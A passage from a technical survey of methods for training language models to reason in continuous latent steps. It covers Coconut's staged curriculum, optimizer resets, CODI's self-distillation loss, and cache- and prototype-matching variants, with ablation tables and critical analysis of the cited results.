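Coconut removes whole steps and puts continuous thoughts where they were. With one thought per step, the egg problem goes through three stages.

| Stage | Thoughts after the question | Text that the loss scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 16-3-4=9, 9*2=18, answer 18 |
| 1 | $z_1$ | 9*2=18, answer 18 |
| 2 | $z_1, z_2$ | answer 18 |

In general, let the solution have steps $S_1,\dots,S_T$ and let $c$ be the number of thoughts per step. The loss at stage $k$ is

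$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_{j=k+1}^{T}\log p(S_j \mid x, z_{1:ck}, S_{k+1:j-1}) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, z_{1:ck}, S_{k+1:T}),$$

where $z_{1:ck}$ means all the thoughts so far. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, give only the second term when they summarize Coconut, but Hao and colleagues score all the remaining text, and the written steps turn out to be essential.

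In stage 1 of the egg problem, the loss first scores the "9" that begins "9*2=18". The model has not written 16-3-4=9, so it has to work out the 9 internally, and the gradient from that token reaches $z_1$. The token "18" probably provides less training signal for $z_1$, because teacher forcing has already put the 9 in the input. The thought could still represent either 7 or 9, but the model must be able to work out 9 by the time it writes the next equation.

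The loss does not require $z_1$ to represent the equation it replaced. Hao and colleagues note that the objective trains the thoughts to help predict later reasoning, not to compress the removed text. As with the answer-only loss, the model could even ignore the thought and compute 9 at the marker that closes the latent section. Stepwise internalization shows that models can absorb written steps without any continuous thoughts.

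Once $k$ reaches $T$, the sum is empty and only the answer-only loss remains, but the model now starts from weights trained in the earlier stages. This final stage takes up most of the training. On arithmetic, Hao and colleagues spent 6 epochs on written solutions and 9 on the three mixed stages, then removed all remaining steps and continued to epoch 50. Short problems lose their last written step sooner, and the egg problem already has none in stage 2.

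### The stages or the thoughts?

Hao and colleagues' original GPT-2 experiments included versions of Coconut with one component removed, so we can compare the effects of the stages and the vectors fed back.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Stages, nothing in the gap | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Stages, pause tokens in the gap | 24.1% | 96.6% |
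| Coconut: stages and continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |

Coconut became well known partly because it beat written reasoning on ProsQA by almost 20 points. Going by the table, nearly all of that gain came from the stages, since a model trained in the same stages but with nothing in place of the removed steps did almost as well. This fits later evidence that Coconut's ProsQA answers hardly depend on its continuous thoughts.

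On GSM8K, both the stages and the continuous thoughts mattered. Continuous thoughts without stages did slightly worse than no reasoning, while stages without extra positions added 5.1 points. Replacing pause tokens with continuous thoughts added 10 points. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the pause-token comparison in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* and found nearly the same gap, with 26.4% for pauses and 35.7% for continuous thoughts. On ProsQA, their scores were 95.4% for pauses and 98.0% for continuous thoughts.

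The 10 points may overstate what the fed-back vectors contribute, because Coconut's schedule is coarse. Stepwise internalization removes tokens gradually and puts nothing in their place. It reached 30.0% on GSM8K, about four points below Coconut, while Coconut's schedule with nothing in place of the removed steps reached 21.6%. Hao and colleagues left combining a finer schedule with continuous thoughts for later work. They found that adding three thoughts per step at once made the loss spike and slightly lowered accuracy, so a more gradual schedule might well help Coconut too.

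Testing only on familiar problems can also miss an effect of recurrence. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared five small models on an extended version of ProsQA. All five solved problems like those in training, but only the two with recurrent latent steps generalized well to longer chains. The model trained on written proofs did not. The two recurrent models had no written solutions to learn from, so the answer was enough of a training signal on this synthetic task.

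Coconut's early gains on larger models were modest, raising GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. These runs used one thought per step and a single epoch per stage after the first. Hao and colleagues suggest that extensive training on text makes it harder to switch to latent reasoning. Later figures for Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B vary widely. Cui and colleagues measured 37.0%, while Yerram and colleagues list 45.3%, which they took from the CODI paper. They also list 53.0% for CODI and 61.9% for written reasoning.

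### Why the optimizer needs a reset

Each change of stage also causes trouble for the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes in the weights. These experiments use AdamW. For every weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients, known as momentum, and a running average $v$ of their squares. Ignoring some corrections, it moves the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

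where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the usual settings, $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 updates and $v$ roughly the last 1,000.

Removing a written step changes the loss immediately, but both of the optimizer's averages are still based on gradients from the old loss. Suppose a weight's gradients had a typical size of 0.01 and averaged out to zero because the model had nearly mastered the stage. The new stage brings steady gradients of 0.1. The momentum adjusts quickly while $v$ is still small, so after about 15 updates the weight is moving five times as far per update as it would with a fresh optimizer. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer after each removal to prevent this kind of instability. Without the reset, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell to zero and stayed there.

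Chen and colleagues tested the reset in Coconut-style training on GSM8K-Aug, with one thought per step and the same starting model as in their answer-only runs.

| Staged training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remaining written steps scored, optimizer reset | 31.2% |
| Remaining written steps scored, no reset | 24.7% |
| Only the answer scored | 18.7% |

Scoring only the answer had done no better than answering immediately. The best staged run reached 43.1%, closing about half of the gap to written reasoning. The reset made a difference of only 1.5 points in the first stage but 7.1 points by the sixth, which is consistent with each transition doing some damage.

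Chen and colleagues explain the damage differently from Deng and colleagues. They found that gradients spiked at each transition when they reset the optimizer and were much weaker when they did not, and they conclude that stale momentum keeps the model from adapting to its new thoughts. But a reset also changes the weights abruptly, because a fresh AdamW optimizer moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate on its first update, whatever the size of the gradient. Chen and colleagues count this "exploration shock" as part of the benefit, and their experiment can't separate its effect from that of removing stale momentum.

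### Forgetting earlier stages

Cui and colleagues found that after Coconut's training is finished, a model given one thought for a three-step problem often gives the answer immediately instead of writing out the other two steps, as it was trained to do in an earlier stage. They suggest that the last stage, in which the answer always follows the marker that closes the latent section, overrides what the model learned earlier.

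Their remedy is to keep training on examples from earlier stages. At stage $k$, they draw examples from each stage $i \le k$ in proportion to $i+1$. In stage 3, 10% of the examples have fully written solutions, 20% come from stage 1, 30% from stage 2 and 40% from stage 3. When given fewer thoughts, the model could then write the remaining steps. Its accuracy with all reasoning latent also rose, from 34.09% to 41.06% on GSM8K-Aug, close to the 43.56% for written reasoning. One of the paper's later tables still gives 34.09% for the improved model, which looks like a copying error. On a version of the dataset with solutions in ordinary sentences, accuracy rose from 24.90% to 33.48%. These gains probably come from the written steps in the earlier-stage examples, which keep sending gradients to the early thoughts, so training never relies entirely on the answer-only loss.

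But mixing stages doesn't always help. Aswal and colleagues trained a version of Coconut that drew examples from other stages with probability 0.3, and it scored 30.8% on GSM8K, 4.9 points below ordinary Coconut. The results may differ from Cui and colleagues' because this recipe keeps less of the earlier material in the late stages. Mixing does seem to have prevented forgetting. When the researchers removed the thoughts at test time, the mixed model's accuracy rose to 39.1%, presumably because it went back to writing its solutions, while ordinary Coconut's fell to 7.7%.

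*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems and checks accuracy at every level to catch forgetting. Training goes back only if accuracy has dropped, returning to the easiest level that fails and staying there until performance recovers.

### When the last written step disappears

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tracked Coconut through its training stages on ProsQA to see when it stops following the chain of statements. They edited 405 test problems so that the other option became correct, then counted how often a model that had solved the original switched its answer. Over stages 2 and 3, GPT-2's accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the rate of switching fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Late in training, the model still got 96.8% right when an edit left the answer unchanged, so the edits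 themselves did not cause the fall in switching.

In stage 3, the share of switches fell most steeply for three-step problems, which had just lost their last written step. To check whether longer training was the cause, the researchers kept the model in stage 2 for six more epochs. The share held steady, then fell in the first epoch of stage 3. This is good evidence that the remaining written text had been keeping the model on the chain, at least for this model and task.

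Jin and colleagues then tried two repairs. Mixing in earlier stages preserved the ability to follow an edit when some steps were still written, but made no difference once every step was latent. Giving each thought its own target worked better. They trained the vector fed into each latent position to predict the first token of the category that the missing step would have reached. The final share of switches was 30%, compared with 10% under the standard schedule and 72.5% for a model that wrote its reasoning.

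Coconut's loss includes the answer at every stage, so the model can learn from the beginning to go straight from question to answer. Cui and colleagues instead scored only the next written step in the early stages and also mixed in older examples. Accuracy on ProsQA fell from 97.8% to 93.6%, but the model now depended on its thoughts. Adding strong noise to them cut accuracy to 4.4%, while the original model had lost nothing. Neither training change had this effect alone. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the noise must have disrupted the model's output more generally, and the test doesn't establish that the thoughts held the correct chain.

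## What do latent steps learn when the student copies the teacher at one position?

By its last stage, staged replacement has removed all the written steps, and the loss covers only the answer. CODI keeps the written solution in training throughout, in a separate forward pass through the same model. Shen and colleagues designed it this way because they think Coconut performs worse than written reasoning due to forgetting between stages.

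### Two runs through one model

The model processes every training problem twice. In the teacher run, it receives the question and the written solution and learns to predict the solution and the answer, as in ordinary training. In the student run, it receives only the question, produces six continuous thoughts, and learns to predict the answer. Both runs use the same weights (self-distillation), so the teacher's only advantage is the written steps in its input.

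The total loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = w_1 L_T + w_2 L_S + w_3 L_D,$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are fixed weights.

The teacher's loss, $L_T$, is the usual next-token loss on the written solution and the answer, and the student's loss, $L_S$, is the answer-only loss. The distance loss, $L_D$, measures how far the student's hidden states are from the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". There the model is about to produce the first token of the answer. If $h^l$ is the hidden state at the colon in layer $l$, and the model has $M$ layers, then

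$$L_D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \frac{\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}} \big\rVert_1}{\sigma_l}.$$

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. Hidden states are much larger in some layers than in others, and those layers would dominate the loss, so Shen and colleagues divide each layer's distance by $\sigma_l$, the standard deviation of the teacher's states in that layer over the current batch. Their sample code uses a smoothed L1 distance, which behaves like a squared difference when the gap is small.

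The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which makes the training program treat the teacher's state as a constant. Without it, training could also shrink the distance by moving the teacher's state toward the student's, which would make it a worse target. The teacher's state still changes during training because the two runs share their weights, but the teacher's own loss keeps that state useful for predicting the answer.

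Matching at the colon also partly avoids the problem that a question can have several correct solutions. Two solutions that add the same numbers in different orders produce different intermediate hidden states, but they reach the same total, so their states just before the answer are probably more alike.

### Does the shift argument justify the loss?

Shen and colleagues support their choice of token with an argument about attention. Let $Q$, $R$ and $P$ be the vectors for the question, the written reasoning and the answer prompt, and let $q$ be the query at the colon, the vector that determines how much attention each earlier position gets. One attention head computes

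$$a = W_V[Q;R;P]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[Q;R;P])^{\top} q}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices. If we drop the softmax and the scaling by $\sqrt d$, the expression splits into a sum over positions:

$$a \approx a_{\text{none}} + W_V R\,(W_K R)^{\top} q.$$

Here $a_{\text{none}}$ is the output without written reasoning. The reasoning therefore adds a shift to the head's output, and the researchers conclude that the student can learn this shift by minimizing a simple distance to the teacher's state.

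The approximation leaves out something important. Softmax weights add up to one, so attention paid to the reasoning comes at the expense of the question and the prompt. If the reasoning receives a share $\lambda$ of the attention, the output is

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{none}} + \lambda\, a_R,$$

where $a_R$ is the average over the reasoning alone. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the head keeps only 60% of its original output. Even this formula assumes that the query and the other vectors are the same with and without the reasoning, which stops being true after the first layer. The researchers also carry the sum through the rest of the layer as if it stayed a sum, although that part of the network is nonlinear.

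More basically, any two vectors differ by a shift, so finding a shift does not show that six continuous thoughts can produce it. The argument also gives no reason to prefer L1 to another distance.

A simpler justification for the loss is that the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token from the last layer's state at the colon, so a student that matches that state exactly gives the same probabilities as the teacher. Matching the other layers helps with the rest of the answer, because later tokens attend to the colon's vectors in every layer. But those tokens can also attend to the written solution in the teacher's run and to the thoughts in the student's, so their predictions may still differ. Shen and colleagues found that performance improved when they removed problems whose answers begin with a minus sign. They suggest that important information may be one token later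 in those cases.

### Why the last written step has to go

CODI removes the last step from the teacher's reasoning, so in the egg problem the teacher gets only 16-3-4=9 before it predicts 18. If 9\*2=18 were left in, the teacher could copy 18 from it, and its state at the colon might contain little more than the answer, which the student's loss already includes. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%. Removing it means the teacher has no written reasoning for one-step problems.

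Shen and colleagues also removed or changed other parts of the method.

| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.1% |
| Full CODI | 43.7% |
| No distance loss | 24.5% |
| Last written step kept | 31.7% |
| No projection network between thoughts | 42.5% |
| Separate, fixed teacher | 27.1% |
| Separate, fixed teacher; student also learns to write solutions | 42.2% |
| Separate teacher trained alongside; student also learns to write solutions | 42.7% |

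The shared model beat the fixed teacher by 16.6 points, and Shen and colleagues give two reasons. A finished teacher's target is too hard for an untrained student, whereas a shared model starts both runs from the same point. Sharing also makes both runs represent information in the same way, while two separately trained models can store the same content in different coordinates.

The table suggests that neither reason explains much of the gap. Teaching the student to write solutions, with the teacher still separate and fixed, recovered 15.1 of the 16.6 points. The remaining differences are about as large as the sampling error of a single score on 1,319 problems, about 1.4 points. Sharing seems to help mainly because the student also learns written reasoning.

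Without the distance loss, the model could write good solutions, but its latent accuracy was only 5.4 points above that of immediate answers. The distance loss without practice in writing added 8 points, and the two together added 23 to 25. The small gain without the distance loss may explain why the answer-only models that Chen and colleagues trained gained nothing, even though they started from a model that could write solutions.

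### Accuracy

Shen and colleagues trained on GSM8K-Aug and tested on GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic problems. SVAMP contains variations on elementary problems, GSM-Hard is GSM8K with much larger numbers, and MultiArith contains multi-step problems.

| Model and training | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, immediate answer | 19.1% | 16.4% | 4.3% | 41.1% |
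| GPT-2, CODI | 43.7% | 42.9% | 9.9% | 92.8% |
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 44.1% | 41.8% | 9.8% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, immediate answer | 30.9% | 44.1% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 55.6% | 61.1% | 12.8% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, written reasoning | 61.6% | 66.7% | 15.6% | 99.3% |

CODI was the first method with continuous thoughts to match written reasoning on GSM8K, though only with GPT-2. Others have reproduced both the match on GPT-2 and the gap on Llama. Aswal and colleagues measured 41.8% for CODI on GPT-2 and 41.9% for written reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested the released Llama model and got 55.5%, compared with 61.9% for written reasoning. The gap was much larger on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where Yerram and colleagues got 44.5% with CODI and 68.2% with written reasoning. So CODI may match written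 reasoning on GPT-2 partly because GPT-2's written reasoning is weak.

Shen and colleagues attribute the GPT-2 CODI model's slight lead over written reasoning on the three other tests to less memorization, since it solved 81.5% of its training problems and the written-reasoning model solved 99.1%. Llama's CODI model also fit its training data less closely, but it trailed written reasoning on all three tests. Yerram and colleagues examined generalization more directly by training on three-step problems with only half of the equation patterns in the data. CODI solved 41.9% of new problems with familiar patterns and 27.1% with unfamiliar ones. Their latent method did better on both, but its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 56.5% to 42.9%.

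On commonsense questions, CODI beat written reasoning in both studies that tested it, but the continuous thoughts may not be the reason. Yerram and colleagues reported 77.1% for CODI and 74.4% for written reasoning on CommonsenseQA. Ferreira and colleagues used a version with human explanations and reported 66.4% for CODI and 62.9% for written reasoning, but a model trained to answer immediately got 68.3%. On ProsQA, where training in stages gave over 95% with or without continuous thoughts, Aswal and colleagues measured only 80.0% for CODI and 79.0% for written reasoning.

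### What the thoughts are free to do

For GPT-2, the distance loss compares 12 layers of 768 numbers only at the colon, so each problem has 9,216 target values, which provide far more information than a short answer. The six thoughts must together bring the model to the right state at the colon, but the loss does not constrain which thought holds which intermediate result, or whether any of them holds one. In the egg problem, the 9 could be in the first thought, in the fourth, or spread over several.

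*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes this kind of training for not supervising the thoughts directly, which it says can make them too similar. Shen and colleagues mention a related difficulty: the gradient for the first thought must travel back at least six steps.

Even so, the thoughts often contain recognizable numbers. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, 6 times as many on Tuesday, and 41 in total by Wednesday. The written solution is 4\*6=24, 4+24=28, 41-28=13. Applying the model's output matrix to its hidden states gave 24 at the marker that opens the latent section, 28 at the second, fourth and sixth latent positions, and only punctuation at the positions between them. The 13 appeared only at the colon, as we would expect if the student follows a teacher that never sees the last equation.

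Among correctly answered problems with one intermediate result, that result was among the top five decoded tokens 97.1% of the time. For problems with three intermediate results, the figure was 75.0%. However, this kind of decoding is weak evidence about what CODI's training does, because Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results even more often in a model that was trained in stages with pause tokens and has no continuous thoughts.

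### A task with known intermediate values

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on a task in which every step depends on the one before. The model receives numbers $x_1,\dots,x_{n+1}$ and has to compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

In a two-hop problem with inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first hop computes 6\*9+1=55 and subtracts 50 to get 5. The second hop computes 5\*4+1=21, which is the answer. The teacher's written trace contains every state except the last. The student has six latent steps, and the distance loss applies at a marker just before the answer. The model is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads.

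On two-hop problems, Liang and Pan could decode the intermediate value $s_2$ at all six latent positions, with both the model's output matrix and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on hidden states). They could not decode the last input, $x_3$, at those positions, but they could at the answer marker, which attended directly to $x_3$. So the model computed $s_2$ first and combined it with $x_3$ just before answering. The teacher has to do the same, since its trace ends at $s_2$.

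To test whether the answer depended on these values, Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same $x_3$ but different $s_2$ and copied hidden states from one into the other. Copying the states at the opening marker changed the answer to that of the problem they were copied from in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first latent position, 71.5% at the second, and almost zero at the fifth and sixth, although $s_2$ could still be decoded there.

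Blocking the answer marker's attention to the whole latent section, including its two markers, cut accuracy to 3.8% on problems the model had solved. Restoring attention to only the second latent position raised accuracy to 97%, while restoring attention to only the sixth raised it to 28%. The model probably stores $s_2$ in several places, so changing a late copy has little effect while the earlier ones remain.

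### When the model takes a partial route

On three-hop problems, most training runs produced both intermediate values in order, with $s_2$ decodable early in the latent section and $s_3$ near its end. Some runs showed only $s_3$. On problems with four to 31 hops, the longest tested, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate values. On the 31-hop problems, neither raising the number of latent steps to 20 nor using up to seven layers reliably produced a longer sequence.

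The arithmetic makes this partial route possible. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 reduces 50 possible states to 5, which means much of the earlier history no longer affects the answer. About 59% of inputs share a factor with 50, and all of these merge states in this way. If the modulus is prime, no input merges states, so the answer depends on the whole history.

The table compares accuracy for different moduli in models trained on sequences of up to 32 numbers. The second column gives the share of possible inputs that keep all states distinct.

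| Modulus | Inputs that merge no states | No written or latent reasoning | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 47 (prime) | 100% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 49 | 88% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 49% | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 41% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 48 | 34% | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |

With a prime modulus, CODI mostly failed to learn the task, and even the last intermediate value was no longer decodable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables on 50 states. On problems with seven or nine hops, the last intermediate value was decodable if some tables merged states, but not if every table was reversible. On problems with up to four hops, the model went through the states in order even with reversible tables. The number of hops at which it stops doing so therefore depends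 on the task.

Liang and Pan also removed parts of the loss on the 31-hop problems. The last intermediate value still appeared in the latent steps without the distance loss, and disappeared only when they removed the teacher's loss as well. In this task, the intermediate value seems to come from training the shared weights on written steps, and does not require copying the teacher's state at one position. On GSM8K, removing the distance loss lowered accuracy by 19 points, so a model may learn from the teacher's loss to compute intermediate values but still need the distance loss to use them in its answer.

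## What changes when the latent steps are matched to a teacher's whole internal trace?

CODI trains the student to match the teacher's hidden states only at the colon before the answer. Training could also match the states the teacher computes during its reasoning, but the teacher and student reason for different numbers of steps. A GSM8K-Aug solution has about 20 tokens, so GPT-2's 12 layers compute about 240 hidden states for it, while the student may have only six latent steps. The designer has to decide which teacher states each latent step should match.

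*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to supervise intermediate steps. It analyzes how a simplified one-layer transformer learns parity, where the answer depends jointly on several of the $m$ input positions. If $r$ inputs matter only in combination, the gradient that identifies them shrinks as $m^{-r}$, while the noise shrinks only as $1/m$, so the number of training examples needed grows roughly as $m^{2(r-1)}$. With 16 positions, and ignoring constants, that is 256 examples for a pair of inputs and about 17 million for a group of four. Supervising the intermediate results lets the model learn one pair at a time. The figures don't carry over to deep transformers, but the argument fits Liang and Pan's finding that CODI learned only the last one or two intermediate values on long problems.

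### Selecting individual states

In their 2023 work on predicting hidden states, Deng and colleagues arranged the teacher's states in a grid of $L$ layers by $T$ tokens and selected a diagonal. Layer $l$ supplies its state at token

$$t_l = \min(\lfloor 1+\Delta(l-1)\rfloor,\, T),$$

where $\Delta$ sets the spacing. With $\Delta = 2$, the first layer supplies its state at the first token, the second layer at the third token, and so on. A second network, the emulator, predicts these states from the question, one in each of its own layers, and the student answers from the predictions. There are no continuous thoughts here, because nothing goes back in as an input. The diagonal makes the emulator's task harder gradually, since each layer has to account for only a little more of the solution than the one before.

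Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of states. On four-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small, validation accuracy was 100% with the diagonal, 84.4% or 57.6% with a single layer's states, depending on the layer, and 29.9% with every layer's state at the first position. That position holds a separator that comes before any reasoning, and the model scored 29% on the test set without any reasoning. Depth also mattered. On five-digit multiplication, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium reached 96%, compared with 2% when it answered immediately, while the 12-layer Small reached 10%.

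*Compressed Chain of Thought* (Cheng and Van Durme, 2024) applies the idea to thoughts that the model generates one after another. The paper trains Llama 2 7B on GSM8K's original solutions, which are written in ordinary sentences. For a solution with $m$ tokens, a small scoring network chooses $k = \lceil rm \rceil$ positions, so a 100-token solution with $r = 0.05$ gives five targets. Each thought learns to match the teacher's states at one of these positions, layer by layer. The loss is the squared error divided by the variance of the target.

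The scorer mostly chose punctuation and articles. These can still be useful targets, because the hidden state at a full stop has attended to the whole sentence. Choosing evenly spaced tokens instead worked about as well.

Accuracy was 8.9% with no reasoning, 15.1% with $r = 0.05$, 17.9% with $r = 0.10$ and 31.5% with written reasoning. The same numbers of pause tokens gave 9.2% and 9.9%. But when Cheng and Van Durme gave the model the teacher's true states at the selected positions, it did as well as with the full written solution, even for small $r$. So a few states held enough information, and the model lost accuracy because it could not reproduce them. The true states may have made the task too easy, though, because these solutions include the last step and a late state could already contain the answer. CODI removes that step for this reason.

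The errors also accumulate because each thought is the input for the next. Accuracy stopped improving at about $r = 0.2$, and Cheng and Van Durme suspect that the accumulated error eventually outweighed the benefit of more thoughts. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes the same problem in latent reasoning generally, with self-generated vectors drifting further from the inputs the model was trained on as the sequence gets longer.

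### Matching the teacher's memory

Each attention head computes a key and a value at every position. Later positions compare their queries with these keys to compute weights, then use the weights to average the values. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Since later positions get information from earlier ones only through this cache, a student that reproduced the teacher's cache exactly could answer as if the written solution were in its context.

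Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KAVA*, train 24 latent steps to match a shortened copy of the teacher's cache. In each head of each layer, they give token $i$ the score

$$S_i = \lambda I_i + (1-\lambda) R_i,$$

where $I_i$ is the average attention that the answer tokens pay to it, and $R_i$ is higher if its key is unlike the other keys. They usually set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and keep the 24 highest-scoring entries. Each head makes its own selection, so the target for one latent step may combine the entry for "9" in one head with the entry for "=" in another. With $\tilde K_t, \tilde V_t$ for the teacher's remaining keys and values, $K_s, V_s$ for the student's, and $M$ latent steps, the loss is

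$$L_{KV} = \frac{1}{2M}\left(\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde K_t]-K_s\rVert_p^p + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde V_t]-V_s\rVert_p^p\right).$$

The exponent $p$ is 1 or 2. KaVa keeps all three parts of CODI's loss and adds this one. It also uses a shortcut from an earlier method, PCCoT. The model updates all 24 thoughts at once and repeats this three times, which takes far fewer passes than generating them in order.

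The researchers trained on GSM8K-Aug with its equations and on a version with solutions in sentences. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model and training solutions | Immediate answer | CODI | PCCoT | KaVa | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, equations | 31.5% | 37.5% | 20.5% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, sentences | 31.5% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, equations | 30.9% | 55.6% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
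| Llama 3.2 1B, sentences | 33.1% | 49.7% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, equations | 41.7% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentences | 41.7% | 55.9% | 47.6% | 60.0% | 68.4% |

PCCoT is the closest comparison to KaVa, because it has CODI's loss and parallel updates but no cache target. On the 1B model, the cache target added 3.1 points with equations and 5.0 with sentences. The gaps on the other two models are much larger, but there Kuzina and colleagues tuned several settings for KaVa and only the learning rate for the older methods. On Qwen, PCCoT scored below immediate answering, which suggests that it was poorly tuned.

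Kuzina and colleagues report that KaVa loses less accuracy than other methods when the solutions are written in sentences. KaVa lost less than CODI on the two smaller models, but on the 3B model it lost 5.7 points and CODI lost 5.1. On Qwen, PCCoT lost 1.4 points and KaVa lost 2.5, though PCCoT's accuracy there was already very low.

When the teacher's trace consists of equations, KaVa hardly compresses it, because most solutions fit in 24 latent steps. The thoughts then often decode to the teacher's text almost token by token. In one problem, two televisions cost 650 dollars each, and the first thoughts decode to 650, *, 2, = and the beginning of 1300. The second most probable tokens at the first and third positions are 2 and 650, which would give the same product in the other order. For the same problem, the thoughts of the model trained on sentences decode mostly to dollar signs, but the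 model still answers correctly. Kuzina and colleagues suggest that its training targets mixed entries from different tokens.

The exact rule for removing entries may not matter much. Combining attention and diversity worked better than using either alone on the 1B model, but the settings for the 3B model with sentences did not use attention. *Random Attention* (2026) studied the related problem of which cache entries to keep while a model writes out its reasoning, and found that ranking them contributed almost nothing.

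The cache target also works better alongside CODI's distance loss at the colon. Without that loss, KaVa's accuracy on the 1B model fell to between 52% and 53%. Keeping the last written step in the teacher's trace lowered accuracy to 51.2%, a drop almost as large as PCCoT's.

### Matching categories

A latent step can also have several teacher states as its target. Chu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *SPOT*, match one pause token to every state in the paragraph it replaces, after converting each state into a weighted average of word embeddings. They use optimal transport, which measures the cost of moving one set of points onto another. With a single point $z$ on the student's side, there is only one way to move it, and the cost is the average squared distance to the $n$ teacher vectors:

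$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert z-h_t\rVert^2 = \lVert z-\bar h\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lVert h_t-\bar h\rVert^2.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $z$, so the loss has the same gradient as matching the pooled average, $\bar h$, although Chu and colleagues describe it as richer supervision than matching a pooled vector.

*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares categories instead of vectors. Its method, PMPS, learns 24 category vectors, called prototypes, for GPT-2's six thoughts. A small shared network maps each thought and each teacher state into the prototypes' space, where PMPS measures its similarity to each prototype. The Sinkhorn algorithm turns these similarities into shares by rescaling them repeatedly until each state's shares add up to one and every prototype gets about the same total across the batch. Without this balance, all the states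 could end up in one category and match trivially.

The shares then determine which thoughts go with which teacher tokens. If $q_j$ and $q_i$ are the shares for token $j$ and thought $i$, and $u_j$ and $v_i$ are their relative positions from 0 to 1, the matching weight is

$$A_{ji} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_j\cdot q_i}{0.3} - \alpha\,(u_j-v_i)^2\right).$$

The second term favors matching early thoughts to early tokens. For GPT-2, $\alpha$ starts at 2, which multiplies the weight between the first thought and the last token by 0.14. By the end of training, $\alpha$ falls to zero, so the match depends only on the categories.

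The loss penalizes the thoughts if their category probabilities, averaged with these weights, fail to predict a teacher token's shares:

$$L_{\text{thoughts}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_k q_{jk}\log\sum_i A_{ji}\,\phi_{ik}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of teacher tokens and $\phi_{ik}$ is the probability of category $k$ for thought $i$. A second loss predicts the thoughts' shares from the teacher's states. PMPS adds both losses to CODI's and discards the prototypes after training.

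On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 44.35% with PMPS, 40.86% with CODI and 42.08% with SIM-CoT, which adds a decodability loss. The paper also reports that PMPS's thoughts were less similar to one another than those of the other two methods. Llama 3.2 1B scored 56.56% with PMPS, 53.90% with CODI and 56.03% with SIM-CoT, so PMPS beat SIM-CoT by about seven problems. Shen and colleagues' own figures for CODI were higher, at 43.7% for GPT-2 and 55.6% for Llama, and PMPS's lead over those is within sampling error. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 3B Llama scored 11.0% with PMPS, 8.8% with CODI and 21.0% with written reasoning.

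Removing parts of the method on GPT-2 helps show what the categories contribute. Accuracy was 43.82% without the preference for similar positions, 41.70% when the thoughts matched the teacher's states directly, without prototypes, and 42.23% without $L_{\text{thoughts}}$. The second loss treats the teacher's states and the thoughts' shares as constants, so it trains only the prototypes and the small network. The thoughts in the run without $L_{\text{thoughts}}$ therefore received no training signal beyond CODI's, yet that run beat the paper's CODI run by 1.4 points. Supervising the thoughts with categories probably accounts for about 2.1 points of the 3.5-point gain, and the rest may come from other settings or chance.

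### How much detail does the target need?

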